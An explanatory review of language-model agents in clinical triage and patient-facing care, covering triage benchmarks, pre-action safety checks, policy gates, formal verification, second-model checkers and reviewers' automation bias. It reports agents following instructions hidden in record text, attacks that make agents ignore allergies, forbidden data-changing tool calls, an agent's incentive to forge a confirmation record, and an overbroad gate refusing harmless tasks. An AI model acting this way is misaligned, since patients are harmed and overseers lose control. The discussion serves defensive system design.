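| Model alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Model reads the chosen guideline and decides | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| ALLMTS | 95% | 4% | 2% |

On a smaller set of 50 cases, overtriage by the model with web search reached 50% under one way of grouping the urgency levels. ALLMTS had no overtriage on that set and got 98% of the cases right. Five expert nurses averaged 94.4%, or about two fewer correct cases than ALLMTS.

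Giving the model the right guideline to read raised accuracy by 43 points, which was most of the gain. Answering the questions one by one and applying the fixed rule added another five points, which halved the remaining errors. It also left a record of every answer.

The score of 47% probably understates the plain model's ability, because it had to choose among many labels, including both "see" a doctor within 24 hours and "call" a doctor within 24 hours. With five broad bands instead, it got 67% right, while ALLMTS got 96%. In one case, a woman's arm suddenly went weak and recovered within five minutes. The reference answer was to go to the emergency department now, so a model that called an ambulance would have overtriaged her.

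Even so, the plain model's errors were mostly consistent across runs. When the researchers ran the 50 cases ten times each, the model chose the wrong band all ten times for 12 of them, so a majority vote wouldn't have corrected those errors. ALLMTS chose the right band every time for 47 of the 50.

A bigger problem is that LaGrange Medical Software, which owns the guidelines, also produced the cases. A language model drafted each case, nurse editors revised it, and a panel of five triage nurses checked it. Each case tests one question in one guideline and includes enough detail to answer it. The reference label is the result the guideline gives. The paper also discloses in a footnote that the researchers' company, Vstorm, did the work as LaGrange's software development partner.

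On two sets of cases from other researchers, ALLMTS got 41% and 58% right. In more than half of its errors on the first set, it gave no answer, which a nurse would notice. Most of its errors on the second set were confident wrong answers. Clinical experts judged that many of these cases lacked the detail the guidelines need, so a nurse would have had to ask another question. ALLMTS can't ask questions, and it treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version with an "unknown" answer that prompts a question to the caller or passes the case to a nurse. They don't report the plain model's score on these two sets, so it may have done just as badly.

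### Choosing the flowchart

ALLMTS begins after a nurse has asked the questions and written up the answers, whereas a chatbot for patients has to start from whatever they type first. Liu, Yu and colleagues built such a chatbot at the University of California San Diego from 100 American Medical Association flowcharts, and describe it in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (2025). *Nature Health* published the study in April, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

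The San Diego team converted the flowcharts into graphs with 930 yes-or-no question nodes. Other nodes give a recommendation or a short explanation, or send the patient to another chart. One model picks the chart based on the patient's age, sex and opening statement. A second interprets each answer, and a third words the next question in a friendly way.

Becker's describes a test on more than 30,000 simulated interactions, but the researchers tested the two main steps separately, and neither test used whole conversations. To test the choice of chart, they had four language models write 2,000 opening statements each, and the chatbot picked the right chart for 84.7% of them. To test the steps within a chart, they used 37,200 single answers from each of the four models, and the chatbot handled 99.1% acceptably.

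"Acceptably" includes cases where the patient's answer is unclear and the chatbot stays on the question to ask for confirmation, which never counts as an error. For vague replies such as "I doubt it, but I guess it's possible", it moved on with the right answer only 23% of the time and mostly asked for confirmation. That is safer than guessing, but the test can't measure how many patients would get frustrated and leave.

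Most of the measured risk therefore lies in choosing the chart. If a patient answers five questions and errors are independent, the chatbot, at 99.1% per answer, handles all five acceptably 95.6% of the time. Of every 100 patients, about 15 would start on the wrong chart, and about four more would start on the right chart but have at least one answer mishandled.

Some of these mix-ups, such as confusing wheezing with difficulty breathing or painful periods with heavy ones, are probably harmless because similar charts can lead to the same advice. Others could be dangerous. In one simulated case, a 12-year-old girl said an uncomfortable feeling in her chest was making her a bit anxious, and the chatbot chose the anxiety chart. In another, it chose the chart for limping in children for a five-year-old boy with a sore shoulder.

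The chatbot cannot detect that it is on the wrong chart. If Ms A begins with her sore knee, it could follow a knee chart perfectly and never ask about her weight. ALLMTS is better protected because it reads the whole note and looks for the most urgent complaint, which may not be the first one mentioned.

Liu and colleagues suggest also showing patients the three closest charts, which included the right one 95.3% of the time. But to choose the right chart, Ms A would have to know that her weight matters more than her knee.

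### Should the model or the rules decide?

Once the agent has the right guideline, the model could read it and decide. Lu and colleagues compared this approach with fixed rules, using guidelines for lung cancer treatment. Each method received the same patient facts and cancer stage, and had to pick which of nine treatment scenarios applied. The table shows how often each method's choice matched the clinicians' treatment plans.

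| Method | Exact scenario | Broad group |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% |
| Guideline's entry rules added | 59.5% | 75.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning added | 58.3% | 94.2% |
| Nine worked examples added | 35.4% | 93.3% |
| Fixed rules | 79.9% | 94.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning didn't help the model find the exact scenario, and the worked examples made its accuracy much worse. Lu and colleagues conclude that prompting can't reliably replace fixed rules here. But with reasoning, the model found the right broad group as often as the rules did. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong for coarse decisions, though it is fair for exact ones. In triage, the coarse decision between a call today and a call next week may matter most.

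Fixed rules also depend on good inputs. In the full system, a model extracted facts from the patient's record in a set format, and the rules matched them to the right scenario 67.0% of the time. When the model instead supplied a free-text summary and its own guess at the cancer stage, accuracy fell to 24.7%, although the rules were the same.

The advantage of fixed rules also varies. On a set of 440 guidelines, Lu and colleagues' system reached the right conclusion in 96.3% of cases, against 83.7% for the best method without fixed rules. On another set, its lead was under half a percentage point. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and the tasks mostly concerned treatment, so the results may not carry over to triage with current models. GPT-5.2 lost only five points in the ALLMTS test when it read the guideline and made the decision itself, which suggests that stronger models may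 benefit less from fixed rules.

*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) also left the decision to the model, but tested it on real patients' records, from 236 visits to one Hong Kong hospital's emergency department. For each visit, the system retrieved up to two sections of the local triage guideline and similar cases from a store of 3,000 past visits. The model made one provisional rating from the general definitions, one from the guideline and one from the past cases, then reconciled them. Experienced nurses, who couldn't see the original ratings, set the reference standard.

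The system chose the correct category out of five 80.2% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the same model without retrieval. With the categories grouped into immediate, urgent and non-urgent, overtriage fell from 28.8% to 12.7%. Undertriage fell from 1.7% to 1.3%, a change from four patients to three that could easily be chance.

The type of undertriage changed too. The published figures imply that the plain model put four urgent patients in the non-urgent queue, where the usual wait is about four hours. The retrieval system put no one who needed faster care in that queue, but it rated three of the 46 immediate patients as urgent, which usually means a wait of about half an hour. The plain model rated all 46 as immediate. A half-hour wait for someone who needs treatment at once could be worse than a four-hour wait for an urgent patient, so the small drop in undertriage doesn't prove that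 the retrieval system is safer.

Retrieving only past cases worked better overall than retrieving only the guideline, so the guideline wasn't the main reason for the improvement either. The guideline helped most with the most critical patients, while past cases helped most in the middle categories, where written rules may distinguish patients less well.

### Where guidelines fall short

Written guidelines go out of date. The San Diego flowcharts come from a book published in 2011, so they can't cover any medicine introduced since. A clinician can edit a flowchart and see exactly what has changed, which is much harder with a model's training, but this helps only if someone does the editing. LaGrange maintains its guidelines commercially, while a hospital that copied charts from a book would have to maintain them itself.

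A second objection, which Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge, is that labels taken from a guideline favour any system that follows it. The test still measures how faithfully an agent follows the guidelines, which a nurse line that has to use them needs to know. It doesn't show whether the guidelines' advice was right for the patient.

Outcomes are a better test of that, and Wong and Wong could follow up 226 of their patients. Of these, 130 had a life-threatening illness or needed substantial treatment or admission. The retrieval system had put 124 of them in the top three categories, the plain model 122, and the nurses who originally saw them 117. Among the 96 less serious patients, the retrieval system correctly gave 77 a low priority, the nurses 78 and the plain model 66. So retrieval mainly reduced the plain model's false alarms, while the system's advantage over the nurses was in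 catching serious cases. This is encouraging, but the study looked back at records from one hospital and didn't affect anyone's care.

Patients with several conditions are the hardest cases, because most triage guidelines cover one complaint at a time. Ms A has gained weight, has a sore knee and takes a medicine that interacts with the painkiller she has been offered. Links between guidelines help if they cover that combination. Otherwise, the agent could run every relevant guideline and take the most urgent result. That would keep it from overlooking the weight gain because of the knee, but it would add false alarms. If each of three guidelines wrongly escalated 2% of patients, independently of the others, about 6% would be escalated needlessly.

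Taking the most urgent result also doesn't resolve conflicts between the guidelines' advice. A knee guideline might sensibly recommend an anti-inflammatory painkiller to most people, and the agent could pass that on to Ms A while correctly arranging a call about her weight. Lu and colleagues cite recent work on software that resolves such conflicts for patients with several conditions. A simpler protection is to check any advice against her medicine list before sending it.

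## How can an action be checked before it takes effect?

Suppose the agent reads Ms A's message about her sore knee, overlooks the warfarin and proposes an order for 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day for a week. The order is a write action, so software can hold it and run a series of checks before the record system receives it.

| Check | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed request | An order with no dose or no unit | A complete order for a dangerous drug |
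| Right patient | An order in the record of another patient with her surname | A message that staff filed under the wrong patient to begin with |
| Permission | An order from an agent that may only book calls | A harmful order of a kind the agent may place |
| Fresh data | An order based on a medicine list from before the discharge letter arrived | A change that nobody recorded |
| Preconditions | An order placed before the agent has looked up her kidney test | A test that the agent looked up but misunderstood |
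| Conflicts found by graph query | Ibuprofen with warfarin, or with heart failure | A conflict with a medicine missing from the graph |
| Limits | 4,000 mg instead of 400 mg | An ordinary dose that is too much for her |
| Reversibility | An order that goes straight to the pharmacy when it could wait an hour | Harm from tablets she takes before anyone cancels the order |
| Approval | An order that no clinician has seen | An error that the clinician overlooks |

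This order is complete, names the right patient and has an ordinary dose, so the conflict check is the one most likely to stop it. That check is easy to get wrong. *GRASP* (2026) lists common mistakes in a similar check, which confirms that patients on opioids also have naloxone, a drug that reverses an overdose. The mistakes include counting finished orders as active and matching free text instead of a drug code. In Ms A's case, the first would cause false alarms about drugs she no longer takes, and the second could miss warfarin listed under a brand name.

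Data can also change between the check and the action. If a clinician takes an hour to approve an order and the discharge letter arrives during that hour, the approval rests on an old medicine list. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by tying each confirmation to one exact proposal and one version of the data, and by letting the agent use each confirmation only once.

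The last two checks mostly concern how the order goes out. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents, which allows each proposed call, refers it to a person, or denies it. An agent could then send Ms A a weigh-in reminder without asking anyone, but would need approval for any new medicine. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes clinical agents that may only draft orders and queue them for a clinician to sign.

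### Instructions and hard limits

An organisation can tell a model not to do something and can also make the action impossible. MedCP, the hospital research system, does both. It instructs its agent not to change data, filters the agent's queries and uses read-only database accounts. The filter rejects hospital queries that don't begin with SELECT, WITH or DECLARE, or that contain commands such as INSERT or DELETE. It also scans graph queries for similar commands.

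The read-only database accounts enforce the limit. The instructions only make a write less likely, because a model can misread or ignore them. The filter is stronger, but it blocks only the commands its developers thought of. In SQL Server, which holds the hospital records, a SELECT ... INTO query begins with a permitted word but creates a new table. A filter limited to the words that Bellucci and colleagues list would let it through, but the read-only account would still stop it.

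A read-only account can't stop an agent from reading the wrong patient's record, and it won't work for an agent that has to place orders. That agent needs an account with narrow permissions, such as one that can draft orders but not sign them. Mr B's supplier could likewise give its agent an account that can create payment plans but can't access the disconnection system.

It is hard to tell whether a model has followed an instruction. Sentinel, the home-monitoring agent, was told not to escalate solely because a patient had not recently been in contact with clinicians. Kim and colleagues later had two language models sort the 105 readings that Sentinel had rated higher than the clinicians did. The models labelled about 15 of them "clinical oversight gaps", meaning that Sentinel had escalated when a patient with complex illnesses had gone weeks without contact.

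This may not be a breach, because the instruction only forbids escalating solely for lack of contact. In one published case of overtriage, Sentinel listed six days without contact as one of five reasons, alongside dangerously high blood pressure and a sudden drop in pulse. Both reviewing doctors agreed that it was an emergency. The 15 labels suggest that lack of contact still influenced the agent, but they don't show whether it was ever the only reason. A better test would count how often Sentinel escalates patients with normal readings and no recent contact.

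To enforce the rule, software could reject an urgent rating unless the agent names an acute finding, such as a sudden weight gain, and the software confirms it in the record. This check would also block some correct escalations whose reasons aren't on the list.

### Constraints on the graph

Developers can write some of these checks in SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language from W3C. A "shape" describes what a certain kind of node must look like, and a validator reports every node that breaks the description. For Ms A, software could add the proposed order to a temporary copy of the graph and validate it against this invented shape:

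```
ex:OrderShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:ProposedOrder ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path ex:doseInMg ;
    sh:minCount 1 ;
    sh:maxInclusive 400 ] ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path ( ex:forPatient ex:takes ex:interactsWith ) ;
    sh:disjoint ex:medicine ] .
```

The first property requires a dose of at most 400 mg. The second requires that the ordered medicine not interact with any medicine the patient takes. Checking this means following the path from the order to the patient, to the medicines she takes, and to everything they interact with. Ibuprofen is among the results, so the order fails.

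But if nobody has recorded her warfarin, the graph contains no such path and the order passes. A third property could block the order unless there is a record that someone confirmed her medicine list after she left hospital.

Shapes can also have severity levels (*PolicyKG*, 2026), so a serious interaction could block an order while a mild one only adds a warning for the nurse.

A validator's report can also help an agent correct its work. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) describes a loop for a graph about models that simulate atoms. When the validator reported that one entry didn't name its training data, a language model found the answer in the original sources and added the triple, and the next validation passed. The same loop could be dangerous in patient care, because an agent that needs a confirmed medicine list to get its order through has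 a reason to write the confirmation itself. Only staff should be able to create that record.

### Policy rules in code

Other rules are easier to write as ordinary code. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured the effect of such rules on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The tools in these tasks accept any well-formed request, even one that the written policy forbids. The study used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. In 78% of the model's failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error.

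The researchers then added four gates, small programs that compare a proposed write with the database and allow it or reject it with a reason. One gate blocks cancellations that the fare rules forbid. The share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs gave almost the same gain. The agent's chance of completing a task in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test and the true gain could be close to zero.

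The gates varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation gate rejected 161 requests and was right every time, while 40 of a baggage gate's 42 rejections were wrong. Reddy and colleagues credit almost the whole gain to the cancellation gate, but that claim seems too strong, because removing this gate from a five-gate version lowered success by only two points. Removing any one of the other four raised success by three to six points, which is a good reason to test each gate separately before using it.

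Gates are most useful when someone gives the agent false information. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate checks the booking record, so the lie doesn't affect its result. All 16 runs with gates succeeded, while each version without them succeeded at most once in 16 runs. But gates don't help an agent find the right action. In another task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five times.

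Developers must also decide what happens when a check breaks. Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open, so if a gate crashes, the write goes ahead. That is tolerable for a baggage fee, but Ms A's ibuprofen order would go through whenever the interaction lookup was down. A clinic should therefore use gates that fail closed, which block the write and pass the case to a person.

A rule can also be too broad. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system with a gate that checks drugs against the patient's condition. Its developers tried applying the gate to every task instead of only to documents such as prescriptions and discharge leaflets. The system then refused harmless tasks that merely mentioned a drug, which lowered its score by 13.8 points on a sample of 50.

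Writing rules by hand is slow, and *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that automatically turns a written policy into gates. Some candidate rules referred to tools that didn't exist, so the system has to filter them before use. Some policies can't become gates because they need judgement. Software can check whether Mr B is on the register of medical needs, but not whether an agent has followed a policy like "offer a plan he can reasonably afford".

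### Dry runs and formal proofs

A dry run tests an action by carrying it out where it can do no harm and examining the result. In PhysicianBench, the test based on questions from primary care doctors, Liu and colleagues give each task its own server, loaded with the patient's record, and the write tools return whatever they create. A hospital could similarly run the action on a temporary copy of the record and compare the copy before and after. For Ms A, the comparison should show only one new order. It would reveal a cancelled appointment or an order that the server rejects, but not that ibuprofen is dangerous for her.

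A dry run must use software that behaves like the real system, unlike the MedAgentBench server, which reports success for orders it never carries out.

Formal verification goes further than testing, because it proves a property for every possible case. Sankar and colleagues wrote their policies in Lean, a programming language whose software can check mathematical proofs. Their program, LEANGUARD, examines each tool call before it runs:

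allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check fails with an error)

For Ms A's order, a permit might let the agent draft painkiller orders. A requirement might be that the agent has read her medicine list since it last changed, and a prohibition might cover drugs that interact with her current medicines. The requirement depends on the order of events, so the policy language includes terms such as "once" and "since". Sankar and colleagues proved that, for all policies and histories, any call the program allows satisfies the policy, so individual calls need no new proof.

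A program that refuses forbidden tool calls was tested on τ²-bench with five Qwen models, ranging from very small to medium-sized. Without the program, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in about 2% of conversations; with it, they carried out none. When the program explained each refusal, the agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the program, a difference that could be due to chance. When it refused calls without explaining why, they completed 68.9%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

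The program can also search for a permitted version of a refused call. In a replay of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, such as a refund to the wrong payment method, it found a permitted version for 88 of them, usually within milliseconds. This suits refunds better than medicines. Reducing Ms A's ibuprofen to 200 mg might satisfy a dose limit, but she shouldn't take ibuprofen at all.

The proof covers only the written policy. If nobody wrote a rule about heart failure, the program can correctly prove that an order harmful to Ms A's heart is permitted. The check also relies on accurate data and on every action passing through it. It compares one call at a time against the history, so it doesn't prove that the agent's whole plan is sensible. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies similar rules about the sequence of actions while the model is generating the call,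 but someone still has to write those rules.

The checks don't cover the agent's messages, either. Ms A can take her daughter's ibuprofen without an order, so a message telling her it's fine could do the same harm as an order. Five types of attack on medical agents still succeeded 21% to 37% of the time with LEANGUARD in place. One of them, getting the agent to ignore allergies, can work through the reply alone. A clinic should treat a message with medical advice as a write action and check it against the patient's record before sending it.

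### Text in a record is not permission

Text inside a record, such as a note or a letter, can contain instructions that the agent follows as if they came from its operator. The system must therefore let the agent use this text as information but never as authorisation for an action.

If a note on Mr B's account reads "customer has agreed to disconnection", the gate should ignore it and check for a consent record that only the consent system can create. LEANGUARD similarly takes its evidence from the underlying database and a log of earlier events. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model may sort information into fixed categories, such as where a value came from, but rules make the decision. The gates in NOMOS use facts from tool results and from what the user says, never the model's own claims. What the user says is weaker evidence when users have a reason to lie, as in the airline task.

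Sankar and colleagues also measured how often attackers could make an agent misuse its tools. Attacks through hidden instructions succeeded 22.3% of the time without LEANGUARD and 3.8% with it. For attacks through direct requests, the success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents in this test had no write permission, so they also completed far fewer legitimate tasks, 12.5% instead of 53.1%. In telecom, where few tasks needed a write, they completed about 75% of legitimate tasks with or without LEANGUARD. A real deployment would have to allow some writes, so it would probably stop fewer attacks.

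### A second model as checker

Rules can't cover every mistake, so organisations often have a second language model review each action. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 5% of them are wrong, and the second model stops 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker stops | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Checker lets through | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

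Ten errors pass instead of 50, at the price of 19 good actions blocked.

These rates are realistic for current open models. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, copied correct runs of MedAgentBench tasks and planted one error in each copy, producing 416 faulty copies. Six models judged the correct and faulty versions separately. Each model caught between 71% and 96% of the errors and wrongly flagged between 1% and 14% of the correct runs.

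A checker's accuracy depends more on the information it is given than on its instructions. When the models were given only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't tell faulty runs from correct ones. They did much better when they were also given the tool calls and the record's responses. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made them worse at detecting values the agent had misreported, perhaps because the explanation was persuasive. A model checking Ms A's order should therefore get her medicine list directly from the record rather than from the agent's account of it.

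Ghafouri also ran a rule-based program on the same errors.

| Planted error | Rules caught | Majority of six models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Decision that contradicts a lab result | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped lab check | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value that differs from the record | 70% | 35% |
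| Order reported but never placed | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the models caught 97% of the errors, because each caught errors the other missed. The remaining errors, about 12, must all have been misreported values, since the rules or the models caught every error of any other kind. In a sample of 40 wrong "safe" verdicts, nine had explanations that included the fact that the reported value contradicted the record.

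The 97% is probably optimistic because Ghafouri used only correct runs that had already passed the rules, so the rules couldn't raise a false alarm. The planted errors were also single, clear-cut mistakes. Medical training didn't guarantee a better checker. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while no other model missed any.

### Shared blind spots

A checker's score on planted errors can also mislead, because the agent's own errors may be ones that models tend to accept as correct. Suppose a checker stops 80% of planted errors, which suggests it would stop 40 of the agent's 50 errors. But suppose half of those 50 come from a mistake that the checker also makes. If it stops only 20% of that half and 80% of the rest, it would stop 25 errors.

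Adding a second checker helps less than it seems to for the same reason. If each checker misses a share m of errors and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

chance that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each checker misses 20% of errors (m = 0.2) and their misses are independent, two of the 50 errors would get past both. If their misses are correlated at ρ = 0.56, between six and seven would. Together, the two checkers could also block up to 38 good actions.

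The value of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who had models choose the better of two answers. The judges were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers express the loss as an effective number of judges:

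n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With an average correlation of 0.56, these three judges are worth about 1.4 independent ones (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56)). In a group of ten weaker judges (five small open models with two prompts each), the average correlation was lower, at 0.21, but the ten were worth only about 3.5 independent ones. The formula measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, not how accurate the majority will be. The task was different from checking clinical orders, so the exact figures may not apply there.

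Earlier studies had similar findings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The first also found more shared errors among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among the strongest models, so using a checker from another developer may not help much.

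Strong and weak models shared far fewer errors with each other. But in one of the two tests, the majority vote of a mixed group of 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. In the other test, the mixed group did better. A clinic would have to try both groups on its own cases.

Ghafouri's results suggest that adding a different kind of check is more useful than adding more models. On a scale where 1 means flagging every faulty run and no correct runs, combining all six models raised the score only from 0.81 to 0.85. The rules caught every skipped lab check and every order the agent reported but never placed, including those most of the models missed.

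## What does human review catch, and what does it miss?

If Ms A's ibuprofen order passes every automatic check, a clinician may still have to approve it. The clinician can notice things that no rule covers, such as Ms A sounding breathless on the phone last week. But the clinician can only catch mistakes in the cases sent for review, and which cases are sent depends on how much the agent may do alone.

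### From looking things up to acting alone

An agent could handle Ms A's message with any of five degrees of autonomy:

| Degree | What the agent does | What the nurse does |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Collects her weights and medicines | Makes every decision |
| Recommend | Suggests a call today | Accepts or overrides the suggestion |
| Draft | Writes a reply to her | Edits, sends or discards it |
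| Act within limits | Books the call, but passes on anything about medicines | Handles what the agent passes on |
| Act alone | Decides that her message needs no action | Sees the case later, if at all |

An agent that passes some cases to a nurse has acted alone on the rest, even if its developers call it an assistant.

Duke Health's Scout only retrieves information, and the physician decides what to do. According to *Duke Health's answer to EHR information overload* in Becker's Hospital Review, Scout reads a patient's whole record and writes a summary within one to three minutes, linking every claim to its source in the record. Duke's chief digital officer says clinicians in a randomised trial finished tasks about 40% faster with Scout, though the trial has not yet been peer reviewed.

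Duke Cancer Institute gives an AI voice agent more freedom on its nurse triage line. The agent collects details from callers and filters out requests that aren't clinical. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the institute is rolling out the agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations. In a pilot, the agent cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the share fell from 75% to 26%, with a projected saving of 7,200 staff hours a year.

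At those rates, 490 of every 1,000 calls no longer go straight to a nurse. Most are presumably about appointments and paperwork. But if 1% of those 490 included a symptom that a nurse should hear about, the agent would divert about five such patients per 1,000 calls. Yesil's example is a slight fever, which can signal a life-threatening infection in someone having chemotherapy. The drop in calls shows that nurses have less to do, but it doesn't show whether the patients who need a nurse still reach one.

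Cedar (2026) reports on a business deployment close to Mr B's case. Its billing agent, Kora, explains bills, tells patients how to ask about a debt that has gone to collections, and phones people who owe money. Kora handled nearly 400,000 patient calls in its first year. At one chain of clinics, call-centre staffing fell by 22%, and more than 80% of the patients who answered a survey were highly satisfied. These are the vendor's own figures, and a satisfied caller may still have been given the wrong balance.

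Most health systems use agents only for administrative work, executives told Becker's Hospital Review. At Intermountain Health, an agent sorted over 150,000 incoming IT problems in five months, saving an estimated 20,000 staff hours, or about eight minutes per problem. Sending a printer fault to the wrong team does little harm. Mass General Brigham has not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth uses agents to follow up patients like Ms A after they leave hospital, but only in a few departments. Sentinel may be an exception, as Kim and colleagues describe it as already deployed in direct patient care, but their published results all come from previously recorded readings.

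### What wrong advice does to a reviewer

Reviewers who rely on software can make two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes as errors of commission and errors of omission. They make an error of commission when they follow bad advice, as Ms A's nurse would if she approved the ibuprofen. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the software didn't flag, as she would if she never asked about Ms A's weight because the agent didn't mention it.

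Training doesn't reliably prevent errors of commission. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and each worked through six invented cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers planted serious errors in the other group's suggestions, in three of the six cases according to Patel. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT and that the group with the planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

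These physicians were trained, used the tool by choice and could reject anything it suggested, which are protections a hospital would probably cite in its own defence. But the trial compared good advice with bad advice and had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the bad advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives a better idea of how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms radiologists rated correctly.

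| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy. The researchers made up the suggestions, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use for long. It is hard to guess how reviewers would do with rarer errors, because they would have fewer chances to be misled but also less reason to stay alert.

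Showing the evidence can make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers then checked whether a citation supported the model's answer on the questions where a physician and the model disagreed.

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
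|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopts the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician keeps the right answer | 92% | 35% |

So a wrong answer misled about 8 in 100 of the physicians who had been right when it came without support, and 65 in 100 when it came with support. The researchers sorted existing answers and didn't add citations at random, so the supported answers may have been more convincing in other ways. Still, the result is a concern for graph agents, because one of the main reasons to use them is that they can show the triples behind an answer. If Ms A's list is out of date, a real triple from that list could persuade the nurse to trust a wrong conclusion.

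*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), however, found that physicians misjudged an agent less often overall than a non-agentic version of the same model, counting both trust in wrong answers and distrust of correct ones. Physicians still put too much trust in wrong answers from both, at a rate of 23.9% for the agent. The study measured trust by which answer a physician ranked first, which is a much smaller commitment than treating a patient.

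### When people do better with a tool

On average, AI advice can help physicians more than it misleads them. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two randomised trials. In the first, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care than those without it, but took longer. In the second, published this year, physicians diagnosed better with an AI's opinion than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave a first or a second opinion. Physicians with AI didn't clearly beat the AI alone in either trial. Physician review therefore doesn't necessarily improve an AI's answers, even when the AI improves the physician's.

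Taylor and colleagues reported the largest test in real triage, an implementation in three American emergency departments. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool. It is a predictive model, not an agent, so it doesn't search records or call tools. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and a few other details to estimate the risk of death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission. It converts these risks into a recommended level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and briefly explains the recommendation. The nurse can choose a different level.

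The study compared the 180 days before and after each department introduced the tool.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 1 and 2 (the remainder) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses moved many patients out of the crowded middle level and into the faster stream for minor problems. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attribute about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. This is good evidence that nurses with a tool can sort patients more efficiently, but not that they sort them more safely, because wrongly moving a patient to level 4 would also have shortened the middle queue.

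The design is also fairly weak. It had no comparison group, and the first department started using the tool in May 2021, so its "before" period fell in a pandemic winter. Several authors work for companies in the Danaher group, which sells the tool.

In another comparison, a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues summarised by epocrates, triage nurses and a model predicted which patients would be admitted to hospital. The nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were later admitted, and the model identified 70.8%. Adding the nurses' predictions didn't improve the model's performance, which gives less reason to expect much from combining human and model judgment. But predicting admissions is a narrower task than noticing that a particular recommendation is wrong.

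### Omissions and inventions

Reviewing a draft differs from reviewing a recommendation because the draft also determines what the reviewer reads. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a summary of each patient's hospital stay every night for 11 physicians. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* says the agent drafted each summary, checked it against the notes in date order and added citations to reduce made-up details. The agent produced 1,274 summaries, and physicians used its text in 57% of cases when patients went home.

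Physicians gave safety feedback on 100 of the summaries:

| Physicians' rating | Share of the 100 |
|---|---|
| Something missing | 25% |
| Something inaccurate | 20% |
| Something invented | 2% |
| No potential for harm | 88% |

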